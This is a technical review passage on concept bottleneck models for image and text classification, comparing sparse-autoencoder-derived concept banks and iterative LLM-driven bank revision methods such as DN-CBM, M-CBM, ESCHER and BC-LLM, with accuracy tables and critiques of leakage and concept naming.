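The ideal final layer and Debole and colleagues' leakage measure both require the true value of every concept. They are hard to use for comparing a ConceptNet bank with a GPT-3 bank, because the two banks contain different concepts and no standard dataset has labels for both.

De Santis and colleagues get around this by having GPT-4.1 label a sample of images for the concepts they want to test, then checking how well the model predicts those labels on test images. This test works for any bank, but GPT-4.1's labeling mistakes affect the result. The researchers point out that a high score shows only that a concept is consistent and learnable, not that the model has learned it as intended.

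Accuracy can help compare two concept banks if they have the same size and use the same encoder, their NEC or NCC is equal and low, and a bank of random words is trained the same way. Oikarinen and colleagues compared GPT-3 with ConceptNet but did not include a random bank, so the small gaps in accuracy they found could mean that both sources are useful or that neither is much better than random words.

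Even if the concepts clearly beat random words on accuracy, that would show only that their vectors point in directions useful for classification. People have to check whether the concept names match the images, as Yang and colleagues' crowd workers did for concepts from GPT-3, Wikipedia and WordNet.

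## Concept banks learned from a network's own representations

To build a learned concept bank, researchers first look for directions that a trained network already uses in its image vectors, then try to name them. Searching ConceptNet or prompting GPT-3 instead produces words before anyone knows whether the network can detect what they name. With the Label-free CBM, researchers find this out only during training, when a filter deletes the neurons that fail to match CLIP's scores. Other methods add some learned vectors to a bank of concepts expressed in words.

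Each entry of an image vector is already a direction, but a single entry often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for a new set of vectors from which they can rebuild the image vectors. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, write this as minimising

‖A − UC‖².

Each row of A is the vector of one image, each row of C is the direction of one concept, and U contains the amount of each concept in each image. Many pairs of U and C have the same product, so an extra condition is needed to determine the directions. An earlier version of the paper, *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024), lists the conditions that four common methods use.

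| Method | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each row of U has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | Every image gets exactly one concept |
| Principal component analysis | The concept vectors are perpendicular | There are at most as many concepts as dimensions |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | U and C have no negative entries | Concepts add up and never cancel out |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | A small network computes U, and each row has few nonzero entries | There can be many concepts, but few per image |

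### DN-CBM: from image vectors to named features

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, use an SAE to turn CLIP into a CBM, which they call DN-CBM. They leave CLIP's image encoder unchanged and run it on CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images, without using the captions. For an image vector a, the SAE computes

h = ReLU(W_E a)

â = W_D h,

and training minimises

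‖â − a‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

With CLIP's ResNet-50, a has 1,024 entries and h has 8,192, one activation per feature. Each column of W_D is one feature's dictionary vector, and â is the sum of these vectors weighted by their activations. The first term of the loss penalises differences between â and a. The second penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero.

Suppose the image vector is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the image exactly either from the first two, with activations of 3 and 4 (7 in total), or from the third alone, with an activation of 5. The penalty is lower for the single feature, so a combination that occurs often tends to get a feature of its own. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the loss doesn't require that feature to mean anything to a person.

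To name feature c, they take its dictionary vector p_c and compare it with CLIP's text vectors for the 20,000 most frequent English words. The name is the word v with the highest

cos(p_c, E_T(v)).

This works because the SAE reconstructs vectors in CLIP's space. If only feature c is active, the output is a multiple of p_c, and the feature's name is the word that CLIP would match most closely to an image with that vector.

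Finally, Rao and colleagues train a linear layer from the activations h to the classes, with a penalty on the size of its weights. They use the same SAE and names for every dataset, so they need no prompts about the classes. The table shows accuracy with CLIP's ResNet-50.

| Model | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on CLIP | 73.3% | 53.4% | 88.7% | 70.3% |
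| DN-CBM | 72.9% | 53.5% | 87.6% | 67.5% |
| LaBo | 68.9% | – | 87.9% | 69.1% |
| Label-free CBM | 67.5% | 49.0% | 86.4% | 65.1% |

DN-CBM comes close to the linear classifier's accuracy on ImageNet and Places365. This is expected because, if V holds the linear classifier's weights, a final layer with weights VW_D gives VW_D h = Vâ, and the SAE is trained to make its reconstruction â close to the image vector a. The accuracy is therefore not evidence that the concept names are right, and the same is true of any bank that can reconstruct the image vectors.

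Rao and colleagues asked 22 people to rate 15 features and nine single entries of CLIP's image vector. For each one, participants saw 12 images that activated it strongly and the word assigned to it. They rated the features' images as more consistent and their names as more accurate than those of the single entries. Features with a lower cosine similarity to their names received lower ratings, and some of those with the lowest similarity seemed to have no recognisable meaning.

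DN-CBM did less well when its labels were compared with human ones. Rao and colleagues tested it on SUN Attributes, a set of scene photographs labelled for 102 attributes, using the attribute names as the word list. The overlap between DN-CBM's labels and the human ones (the attributes both assigned, as a share of those either assigned) was 18.3%, compared with 22.0% when CLIP scored the images directly against the attribute names.

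### How the word list limits the names

Learned directions still need an outside vocabulary to name them. Rao and colleagues looked at pairs of features that had the same name although their images clearly differed, then changed the word list while keeping the SAE the same.

| Name from the original list | After adding more specific phrases | After removing the original name |
|---|---|---|
| tree | christmas tree | ornaments |
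| tree | tree in field | branches |
| bridges | arch bridge | prague |
| bridges | suspension bridge | lisbon |

The two bridge features were already distinct, but a list of single words couldn't express the difference. Without a word for bridges, the nearest names were two cities, one with a well-known arch bridge and one with a well-known suspension bridge. A user who reads "prague" in an explanation would conclude that the model recognises a city. These selected examples don't show how many of the 8,192 names a longer list would improve.

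A better list helps only where a suitable feature exists. Rao and colleagues found no very fine-grained features, such as the bird parts in CUB, and attribute this to the content and size of CC3M. In an example from De Santis and colleagues, DN-CBM misclassifies a great grey shrike, a grey bird with a black mask across its eyes, as a scissor-tailed flycatcher, and the five concepts that contribute most are "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea". For a melanoma that it classifies correctly, the top two are "magnesium" and "ted".

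### M-CBM: names that the scores have to match

De Santis and colleagues regard a feature's name as "only a hypothesis" about what the feature detects. Their model, M-CBM, therefore doesn't use the SAE's activations as concept scores. It uses the SAE to find candidate concepts and then trains new scores to match the names:

1. They train an SAE on the image vectors of a network that already classifies the dataset in question, so CLIP is not required. They delete features that are never or hardly ever active, as long as this barely affects how well the network can classify from the rebuilt vectors.
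2. For each remaining feature, GPT-4.1 receives ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. Half of the latter are chosen to look similar to the first ten. GPT-4.1 writes a short description and may not use class names. Near-identical descriptions are merged, which leaves 278 concepts for CUB and 2,648 for ImageNet.
3. GPT-4.1 labels up to about 1,000 images per concept, half of them images that activate the feature. It works through grids of 25 and also sees the 25 images with the strongest activations as a reference.
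4. A new layer learns to predict these labels, and a sparse final layer learns to predict the class from the new scores.

The next table compares accuracy at an NCC of 5, which means about five concepts account for 95% of each class score. ISIC 2018 is a set of skin lesion images in seven classes. The version of VLG-CBM in the table tests every image for every concept, which removes the leakage that De Santis and colleagues found in the original.

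| Model | Source of the concepts | CUB | ISIC 2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 76.67% | 79.37% | 76.15% |
| M-CBM | Learned from that network | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% |
| VLG-CBM, all images labelled | Language model | 69.12% | 64.55% | – |
| Label-free CBM | Language model | 58.08% | 61.44% | 62.20% |
| DN-CBM (CLIP's ResNet-50) | Learned from CLIP | 38.21% | 35.38% | 46.71% |

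M-CBM leads the better of the two language-model banks by 4.6 points on CUB, 8.2 on ISIC 2018 and 10.0 on ImageNet. The lead shrinks when more concepts are allowed to contribute, averaging 1.9 points on CUB and 4.6 on ImageNet over NCC levels from 5 to 30. DN-CBM, the other learned bank, comes last on all three datasets, and its ImageNet accuracy is 26 points lower than without the limit on contributing concepts. Learning concepts from a network evidently helps most when that network was trained for the task.

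The methods also differ in the model that labels the images. M-CBM uses GPT-4.1, the Label-free CBM uses CLIP, and VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, an open model, M-CBM's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 72.18% to 56.76%, below that of the Label-free CBM. InternVL3.5 wrote vaguer and more repetitive names, so merging left only 1,768 concepts. On CUB, accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. Much of M-CBM's advantage on ImageNet therefore depends on the model that names and labels the features.

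Leakage remains a problem too. On CUB, De Santis and colleagues replaced the concept names with random ones like "bird pizza" before the labelling step. The real names gave higher accuracy at an NCC of 3 to 5, but accuracy was similar from about 10 upwards. With an average of five nonzero weights per class (an NEC of 5), M-CBM reaches 72.54% on CUB, not far above the 68.91% that Srivastava and colleagues got from random directions in a different set-up.

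GPT-4.1's labels matched CUB's noisy human annotations in 69.5% of cases with the reference images and 65.9% without them. Showing it one image at a time raised agreement to 74.0%, but would have increased the cost of labelling ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. The labels seem to depend more on the concept's name than on the reference images. When De Santis and colleagues swapped five of the 25 reference images for images of an unrelated concept, GPT-4.1 wrongly accepted 23.2% of other images of the unrelated concept, compared with 19.8% of ordinary negatives, a difference that could be due to chance.

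### Selecting concepts for each image

Schrodi and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation instead of an SAE, and present each concept as image crops without a name. Their main concern is how many concepts affect a decision. In the Label-free CBM, each ImageNet class has about 30 nonzero weights, but different classes use different concepts, and an image has a nonzero score on nearly every concept. So on average, 4,238 of the 4,521 concepts influence at least one class score.

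Their model subtracts a learned offset from each concept score, keeps the k highest results and sets the rest to zero. With k = 42 out of 3,000 concepts, it classifies 79.3% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 78.1% for the Label-free CBM and 80.9% for the original network. On CUB and Places365, its accuracy is about half a percentage point below VLG-CBM's. As k gets smaller, accuracy drops quickly with random directions but stays high with the learned concepts, so limiting k also reduces leakage.

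Some concepts were checked by editing photographs. Removing the blade from a picture of a chainsaw lowered the score of the concept whose crops show saw blades from about 0.5 to 0.25. In a user study, participants strongly preferred the model's explanations to those of the Label-free CBM.

### Turning learned features back into text

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, also train an SAE on CLIP's image vectors, but only to find groups of images that share something. One model describes the images that activate a feature most, and a language model summarises the descriptions into candidate concepts. It then scores the candidates, with low marks for anything invisible, uninformative or concerned with the background. From the rest, a greedy search selects the concepts whose text vectors t_j best rebuild the image vectors. Each image becomes a sum of a few of them,

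a ≈ Σ w_j t_j,

and the numbers w_j are its concept scores. Unlike in DN-CBM, changing a concept's wording changes t_j and therefore the scores.

Over 11 datasets, the model averages 86.97%, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on CLIP and 85.72% for LaBo. Gong and colleagues also ran a comparison that changed only the source of the concepts, which few studies do. They passed concepts from a language model and from WordNet through the same filters and selection as their own, and their own concepts gave the highest average accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB. The SAE may not be the reason, since theirs was also the only source based on the training images. Concepts extracted from a different image encoder lowered accuracy, which suggests that how well the concepts fit the network also matters.

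### AnyBottle: only the concepts a task needs

An SAE trained on general data contains thousands of features that any one task can do without. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, select the useful ones with the help of a teacher, an ordinary classifier trained on the same image vectors. They add one concept per round. First they find the images on which the current bank reproduces the teacher's output worst, and the regions of those images that matter to the teacher but not to the current bank. Features that are active in these regions become candidates, each with the score

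‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖.

Here c_j lists feature j's activations on all images, and R is the part of the teacher's output that the bank can't yet reproduce. The score is high if the feature is active where the remaining errors are. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the eleventh round added the concept of a toothed chain, which helped with chainsaws, and the fifteenth added the concept of small spheres, which helped with golf balls. The search ends when accuracy is close enough to the teacher's or stops improving.

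On five of six image datasets, AnyBottle needed 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on the full SAE. On the sixth, which covers skin lesions, it kept about half of the active features. It matched the teacher's accuracy on most datasets and stayed within two points on the others. The method also works on text. Classifying news articles by topic with about 94 concepts gave 90.4% accuracy, the same as with 31,477 features.

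Stammer and colleagues then train the final layer to work with any number of concepts, added in the order they were selected, so an easy image can be explained with only a few. The classifier reached 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla with two concepts, but took 14 to reach 95% on a difficult photograph of a polar bear.

### Features that resist naming

An SAE can have more than 100,000 features, so naming them by hand is rarely practical. According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), the usual solution is to have a language model infer a feature's name from the inputs that activate it.

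Some features have no single name. Schrodi and colleagues looked at the nine strongest crops for each of 100 random ImageNet concepts and found that 12 of the concepts mixed different things. They also tried using GPT-4o to name concepts. Its descriptions were good overall but often poor for abstract concepts and those not centred on an object, so the researchers corrected them or wrote their own.

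A name can also fit the images that activate a concept most strongly but not those that activate it weakly. DN-CBM's raters saw only images with the highest activations, and M-CBM takes most of its positive examples from the top 5% of the images that activate a feature. Weaker activations are checked less, although DN-CBM's final layer uses them too. In Gong and colleagues' model, where the names come from a few top images, one of the three main concepts for a correctly classified Tibetan terrier is "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes", and one for a bassoon is "a long-handled tool".

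Stammer and colleagues measured this gap for text. One language model described a feature from the documents that activate it most, and another used the description to predict the feature's activation on other documents. For AnyBottle's concepts, the correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.47 on news articles and 0.53 on sentences from medical abstracts. The descriptions therefore accounted for only 22 to 28% of the variation (the square of the correlation). For the full set of SAE features, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.45.

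Researchers can name concepts more carefully when the bank is small. For AnyBottle, Stammer and colleagues use an automated system that proposes a name and tests it on generated or edited images, for example to check whether a feature responds to a colour or a shape. They recommend that a person check the results, which is feasible for a few dozen concepts. It is still unclear how reliable the system's names are.

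### Shortcuts that come with the features

A learned bank also inherits any misleading patterns the network has picked up. Rao and colleagues found that a feature named "plane" responds to airport terminals. AnyBottle selects concepts based on how well they agree with the teacher, so if the teacher relies on the background, the bank will too.

Naming a shortcut accurately is useful because a person can then find it and remove it. Rao and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds-100, where every landbird in the training images appears on land and every waterbird on water. They limited DN-CBM to five concepts per class. For landbirds, these were "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic", and for waterbirds "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". They then deleted the five of these ten concepts that do not name birds.

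| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% |
| Landbirds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% |
| Landbirds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% |

The names were accurate enough to guide a correction, which helped most where the background was misleading. A list of bird features from GPT-3 would probably not have included "canoeing", so this shortcut would have stayed hidden.

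Gong and colleagues instead filter out background concepts before training. This makes the explanations look more sensible, but CLIP's image vectors still encode the background, and some of that information could reach the classifier through the remaining concepts. The classifier's reliance on the background would then be harder to notice than if it used a concept labeled "beach".

Deleting shortcuts by name also requires accurate names. A user who sees "beach" knows what to remove, but can't tell from "clic" what the feature detects. "Plane" is worse, because a user who sees it in the explanation for an airport terminal would assume the picture shows a plane.

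## Concept banks revised during training

Stammer and colleagues build AnyBottle's bank by adding features where the current ones reproduce the teacher's output worst. The same idea works for banks of words. A filter can only delete concepts, so if the candidates include nothing that separates a barn spider from a European garden spider, filtering won't help. Researchers have therefore built systems that start with a bank from ConceptNet or a language model and keep changing it. Most of them follow a loop:

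1. Train a classifier with the current bank.
2. Find where the bank falls short, for example in classes that the classifier confuses or concepts that no class uses.
3. Propose new concepts, deletions or replacements.
4. Test the change, then keep it or go back.

The loop can also be one part of a larger system. *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces* (2026) revises the concepts for inputs together with a list of attributes for outputs.

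### Filling gaps in the bank

The residual predictor of the Post-hoc CBM recovers information that the concept bank lacks, but in a form people cannot interpret. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces Res-CBM, which expresses this information as words. Res-CBM starts with the usual ConceptNet query and a list of general concepts from earlier research. It keeps only the terms that also appear as nouns or adjectives in a large set of image annotations, because CLIP should recognise simple words most reliably.

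Let z be the image vector and T the matrix of concept vectors. Res-CBM adds D free vectors, the rows of a matrix U, and predicts

y = W(Tz) + R(Uz),

where W and R are weights. Each training step first updates W using the named concepts alone. It then holds W fixed and trains R and U to correct the remaining errors. At this stage, accuracy means little. With one free vector per class, R(Uz) can reproduce any linear classifier, and Shang and colleagues use ten free vectors for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

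Res-CBM then replaces the free vectors one at a time. It removes one from U and adds a new vector v to the named bank, starting near the average of the existing concept vectors. Training adjusts v to reduce the classification loss plus

0.1 · (1 − average cosine between v and its five nearest candidate words).

The second term draws v towards a small group of related words. If its weight is too low, v ends up far from any word, and if the weight is too high, v settles on a word that doesn't help the classifier.

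Two of the added concepts are "nectar", which helps separate honeybees from dragonflies, and "rough", which separates hawthorns from peaches. Nectar is hardly visible in a photograph, so CLIP is probably responding to the flowers. The names are also approximate, because the vector v only has to be close to a word's vector.

The table gives accuracy before and after the revision. The first five datasets are parts of LAD, a collection of photographs that people labeled with attributes.

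| Dataset | Starting bank | Revised bank | CBM with human labels | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD animals | 78.97% | 89.79% | 89.64% | 94.32% |
| LAD electronics | 77.09% | 80.45% | 78.26% | 86.61% |
| LAD fruits | 43.56% | 66.24% | 55.35% | 73.93% |
| LAD hairstyles | 14.29% | 38.62% | 33.88% | 49.24% |
| LAD vehicles | 75.48% | 83.01% | 79.07% | 86.71% |
| CUB | 59.87% | 62.43% | 65.13% | 72.14% |

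The starting bank's 59.87% on CUB is surprising, because Oikarinen and colleagues got only 2.19% there with ConceptNet terms. Res-CBM also uses the general list and a different underlying network, so the two results are not directly comparable. But everyday words can evidently support a usable bird classifier, so it seems even less likely that ConceptNet itself caused the earlier low result. The revision helped least on CUB, and Shang and colleagues say they still lack a good way to build candidate lists for such fine-grained datasets.

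Targeted revision works much better than searching more of ConceptNet. When Shang and colleagues followed ConceptNet's links three steps outwards from the CIFAR-10 classes, the Post-hoc CBM's bank grew from 175 to 1,058 concepts, but accuracy rose only from 80.4% to 82.1%. Res-CBM reached 88.0% with 247 concepts, ten of them discovered during training.

Liu, Zhang and Gu's *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models* introduces HybridCBM, in which half of the concept bank consists of GPT-3.5 concepts, generated and selected as in LaBo. The other half consists of vectors that training adjusts along with the final layer, without a candidate list. After training, a small language model based on GPT-2 generates a phrase for each learned vector. Liu and colleagues trained this model to turn CLIP vectors back into text.

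With ten concepts per class, average accuracy over ten datasets was 84.27% when GPT-3.5 supplied all the concepts and 85.47% when a fifth of them were learned instead. Accuracy was highest, at 87.13%, when all the concepts were learned, about the same as a linear classifier's 87.09%.

A second experiment shows that this gain doesn't measure whether the concepts' names are accurate. Liu and colleagues added three terms to the training loss, one after another, and had GPT-4o check whether the learned concepts matched bird photographs.

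| Training loss | Accuracy | Learned concepts that match the image |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 84.60% | 0.05% |
| With a term that ties concepts to classes | 84.36% | 34.8% |
| With a term that reduces overlap | 84.29% | 34.1% |
| With a term that makes learned concepts resemble generated ones | 84.54% | 46.2% |

Accuracy stayed within about 0.3 points, while the share of matching names rose from almost zero to nearly 48.5%, the share for GPT-3.5's own concepts.

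The term that ties concepts to classes may make some learned concepts partly repeat the class. It pulls each learned vector towards a cosine similarity of 0.85 with its class name, and the Label-free CBM deletes concepts above that value for being too similar. In the finished model, the learned concepts are about twice as similar to the class names as the generated concepts are.

The naming step can also bring back faults of generated concepts. One learned concept for the palm warbler is "yellowish throat", but others describe its high-pitched song and the number of eggs it lays, though the vectors came from images, which show neither. The GPT-2 model that writes the names was trained partly on GPT-3.5's concepts, which include many such facts.

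### Separating classes that the classifier confuses

*Self-Evolving Visual Concept Library using Vision-Language Critics* (Sehgal, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents ESCHER, a system that automates contrastive prompting. ESCHER starts with a concept bank generated by GPT-3.5 and trains a classifier on CLIP's scores. It treats two classes as confused if they often appear together among the classifier's top three answers, so finding confused classes requires no labels.

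In each round, ESCHER selects about 50 pairs of classes that the classifier confuses. For each pair, it gives the language model both classes' current concepts and asks for visible differences. For a porcupine and a beaver, the sample answer gives "sharp quills" and "webbed hind feet". If a pair is still confused later, the next prompt also contains the earlier suggestions and the new confusion score. ESCHER becomes less likely to select a pair each time it comes back, since CLIP may be unable to distinguish the two classes however they are described. ESCHER adds every suggestion to the bank, and training sets its weight.

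Sehgal and colleagues tested ESCHER with LM4CV, an earlier system that selects a compact bank and trains a linear layer on it. They also tried a larger fixed bank with as many concepts as ESCHER's. Finally, they tested two versions of ESCHER without the history in the prompts, and in one of these they also chose the pairs at random.

| Bank | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Flowers | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
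| Fixed | 84.48% | 63.26% | 94.80% | 86.84% |
| Larger fixed | 86.91% | 66.09% | 94.51% | 86.84% |
| Random pairs, no history | 86.76% | 82.41% | 96.08% | 88.12% |
| Confused pairs, no history | 86.73% | 81.58% | 96.86% | 88.09% |
| ESCHER | 89.63% | 83.17% | 96.86% | 93.76% |

The comparison with the larger fixed bank rules out size as the main reason for most of the gains. Sehgal and colleagues credit the critic, the part of the system that finds confused pairs. But when the language model did not receive the results of its earlier suggestions, confused pairs did no better than random ones on three of these four datasets. The critic therefore seems to help mainly when the model also receives those results.

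The 20-point gain on CUB is probably too high. With a smaller and weaker CLIP encoder, the fixed bank reached 70.90%, and ESCHER raised this to 77.17%. The fixed bank should not have scored lower, at 63.26%, with a stronger encoder, so something may have gone wrong with that baseline. ESCHER also retrains the linear layer in each of its 60 rounds, starting from the previous weights, and some of its advantage may come from the extra training.

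Gains were smaller with other classifiers. LaBo with 16 training images per class changed by −0.4 to +1.1 points. A training-free classifier that averages CLIP's scores over each class's descriptions improved by 0.5 to 2.0 points. Its improved score on CUB, 63.33%, was still below the 64.83% that CLIP reached with class names alone.

In *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models*, Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025) delete concepts as well as adding them. Their agent is a program that calls GPT-4o repeatedly and acts on the results. It keeps lists of the concepts it has generated, the ones it has deleted, and the concept-class pairs it has checked. It includes the deleted concepts in later prompts so that GPT-4o doesn't suggest them again.

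After each round of training on a few representative images, the agent checks which classes each concept supports. It deletes any concept that supports no class, and if two concepts support the same classes to a similar degree, it keeps only the stronger one. It requests new concepts for any class that has none or has exactly the same ones as another class. On CIFAR-10, the pairs of classes with identical concepts included cats and dogs, cars and trucks, and birds and airplanes. The agent stopped after four rounds with nine concepts.

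CoCoBM uses only nine concepts for ten classes, but it scores every concept separately for each class by comparing the image with a text that contains both the class name and the concept. This produces 90 texts, and CLIP could classify the images largely by the class names in them. Roth and colleagues' random words did well for the same reason.

Revising the agent's first concept bank raised accuracy from 72.67% to 74.63% on CIFAR-100 and from 87.45% to 89.51% on Flowers, but lowered it from 85.31% to 85.23% on Food-101. Jiang and colleagues also had GPT-4-turbo judge whether the concepts were true of their class and whether it could identify the class from them. The revised banks scored 9 to 12 points higher on a measure combining the two.

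Checking concepts with GPT-4o made a larger difference. GPT-4o checks every pair of concept and class, and CoCoBM sets a positive score to zero if the two are unrelated. Without this check, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 76.95%, but the interpretability score fell from 79.3% to 39.6%. The extra accuracy came from concepts that GPT-4o considered false for the class. Since one OpenAI model checks the concepts and another grades them, the score may partly measure how well the two models agree.

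### Sampling many banks with BC-LLM

Different banks can explain the same data almost equally well, but the systems above end with only one. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, instead estimate how probable different banks are. Their method, BC-LLM, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses yes-or-no questions as concepts. A language model answers each question for each example, and a logistic regression predicts the class:

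P(Y = 1) = σ(θ₀ + θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θ_Kφ_K(x)).

Here φ_k(x) is 1 if the answer to question k is yes and 0 if no, the θs are weights, and σ converts the sum into a probability. K is usually between 4 and 10. Nobody can list every possible question, so BC-LLM changes one question at a time and visits more probable banks more often.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict from 1,000 patients' notes who will be readmitted. The bank has three questions, and BC-LLM is about to update the third, "Does the note mention the patient being tired?" (All numbers in this example are invented.)

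1. It picks 500 notes at random and holds back the other 500.
2. It looks for what the two remaining questions miss. A language model has already listed short keyphrases for every note. A regression on the first 500 notes predicts readmission from the two questions and the keyphrases. The phrases with the largest weights are "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury".
3. It prompts the language model with these phrases and the two questions. The model suggests new questions and gives each a probability Q. In practice there are ten suggestions, but here there are two, about kidney disease and swollen legs.
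4. The language model answers the new questions for all 1,000 notes, with one request per note.
5. For each version of the bank, BC-LLM calculates L, the probability of the outcomes in the 500 held-back notes.

To calculate L, it averages over the weights that are plausible given the first half of the notes:

L = ∫ p(held-back outcomes | θ) p(θ | first half) dθ.

It then multiplies L by Q. Only ratios matter, so the table sets L to 1 for the current question.

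| Third question | Q | L | w = Q × L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired (current) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Kidney disease | 0.4 | 4 | 1.60 |
| Swollen legs | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

BC-LLM draws one of the new questions with a probability proportional to w. Kidney disease has a chance of 1.60/1.65, or 97%. The drawn question then replaces the current one with probability

α = min(1, (Q_current · sum of w over the new questions) / (Q_drawn · sum of w over all questions except the drawn one)).

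For kidney disease, the fraction is (0.1 × 1.65) / (0.4 × 0.15) = 2.75, so α is 1 and the question enters the bank. If its L had been 0.5, its w would have been 0.20 and α would have been (0.1 × 0.25) / (0.4 × 0.15) = 0.42, so the question would have entered with probability 0.42. BC-LLM therefore sometimes accepts a worse question, which helps it leave a bank that no single change can improve. With only one new question, Q cancels out and α is the ratio of the two L values, capped at 1.

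Splitting the notes is a compromise. The language model would suggest many irrelevant questions if the prompt contained no information from the data, but if the prompt drew on all the data, the formula would accept every suggestion because no data would be left to identify bad ones.

BC-LLM updates each question in turn, for about five rounds. It saves the last 20 banks and averages their predictions. The share of saved banks that contain a concept indicates how certain that concept is. In a real-world test on readmission after heart failure, "history of drug use" was in 76% of the banks and "uncontrolled diabetes" in 41%. "Substance dependence" was in only 6%, but this doesn't mean it is irrelevant, because it overlaps heavily with "history of drug use".

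In that test, Feng and colleagues added four concepts from doctors' notes to a hospital's existing risk model. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.60 to 0.64, compared with 0.59 for a concept bank that the language model wrote only once. Four clinicians rated the relevance of BC-LLM's concepts at 2.5 out of 3 on average, and they rated the other models' concepts at 2.1 or lower.

Feng and colleagues split the species in CUB into 37 families and trained one classifier per family. With GPT-4o-mini, BC-LLM averaged 68.0% accuracy and the one-off bank 64.0%, while the human attributes averaged 65.8%. The 95% intervals overlap widely, so BC-LLM's four-point gain over the one-off bank is uncertain, although the gain was larger with Claude 3.5 Haiku (66.5% against 58.3%). A simpler loop, which shows the language model a few misclassified examples and adds a concept each time, reached 53.8%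 with GPT-4o-mini and 64.0% with Claude. Feng and colleagues attribute its weakness to the small number of examples in each prompt and its inability to revise earlier concepts.

They also tested BC-LLM on patient notes with artificial outcomes that depended on five known concepts, such as smoking and unemployment. With 400 notes, it predicted as well as a model that had the true concepts from the start.

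Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, BC-LLM settles on the best banks as the data grows, even if the language model's suggestions are poor or inconsistent. But the proof assumes that the search has run long enough to converge. With four concepts and five rounds, the search makes only 20 updates, while such samplers usually make thousands. Feng and colleagues found five rounds enough for good predictions but recommend about ten for judging how certain a concept is.

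### Evolving features for text

*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) uses a more direct search that keeps only the best feature list found so far. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes ten yes-or-no features and answers them for every text, and a logistic regression makes the prediction from those answers. The next prompt contains the classifier's errors, how often each feature occurs in each class, and how much accuracy drops without it. Claude then keeps the essential features and replaces the rest. The new list replaces the current one if it does better in cross-validation, where each part of the training data is used in turn as the test set. Otherwise, later prompts include it as a rejected attempt.

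The table gives test accuracy. GoEmotions contains online comments in seven emotion classes. HELOC contains credit reports, converted to text and classified by whether the person is at risk of default.

| Dataset | First list | Evolved list | Claude Haiku 4.5 without features |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 82.7% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| GoEmotions | 34.7% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| HELOC | 65.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

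Revising the concepts helped when the class names didn't make clear which concepts to use. For emotions, the search replaced "presence of exclamation marks", which fits many emotions, with a feature for threats, which suggest anger. News topics are clear from their names, so the first list of concepts was already good enough.

Each test set has only about 100 examples, so the 3.7-point gain on HELOC amounts to about four people per test. The evolved HELOC features are also mostly numerical thresholds, such as whether revolving debt exceeds 40% of the credit limit. Butler and colleagues don't compare their method with an ordinary decision tree, which can find such thresholds without a language model.

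### Replacing the whole bank after training

Revising a concept bank normally means training a new final layer. In *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model*, Du, Dou and colleagues (2025) instead train a hypernetwork, a network that calculates that layer's weights. It takes the text vector of one concept and returns one weight per class. It works for any number of concepts, so a user can swap the entire bank.

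To make the weights sparse, Du and colleagues subtract a threshold from each one and set negative results to zero. They choose the threshold so that the remaining weights add up to a learned number τ. For example, if the weights are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and τ is 1, the threshold is 0.2 and the results are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

With the bank it was trained on, this model matches or outperforms the Label-free CBM at an NEC of about 30, or comes close to it. Using a large CLIP encoder, it reached 80.62% on ImageNet, compared with 79.70% for the Label-free CBM. Du and colleagues then gave the Label-free CBM's prompts to two newer language models and swapped in the resulting banks without further training.

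| Dataset | Original GPT-3 bank | DeepSeek-V3 bank | GPT-4o bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.21% | 94.89% | 94.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.63% | 62.27% | 59.67% |
| CUB | 80.52% | 23.06% | 28.69% |
| Places365 | 51.39% | 37.24% | 35.70% |
| ImageNet | 80.62% | 51.70% | 50.56% |

The swap nearly works on CIFAR-10 but costs 52 to 57 points on CUB. This doesn't mean that the newer language models wrote worse concepts, because the hypernetwork had learned only from GPT-3's. A simplified version shows why that matters. If the hypernetwork were a single matrix H, the final layer's weights would be (TH)ᵀ and the class scores

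y = (TH)ᵀTz = HᵀGz, with G = TᵀT.

Training fits H to the Gram matrix G of the original bank. A new bank has a different G, which distorts every class score even if the new concepts are just as good. Du and colleagues adjust the mean and spread of the new text vectors, but this corrects only part of the difference.

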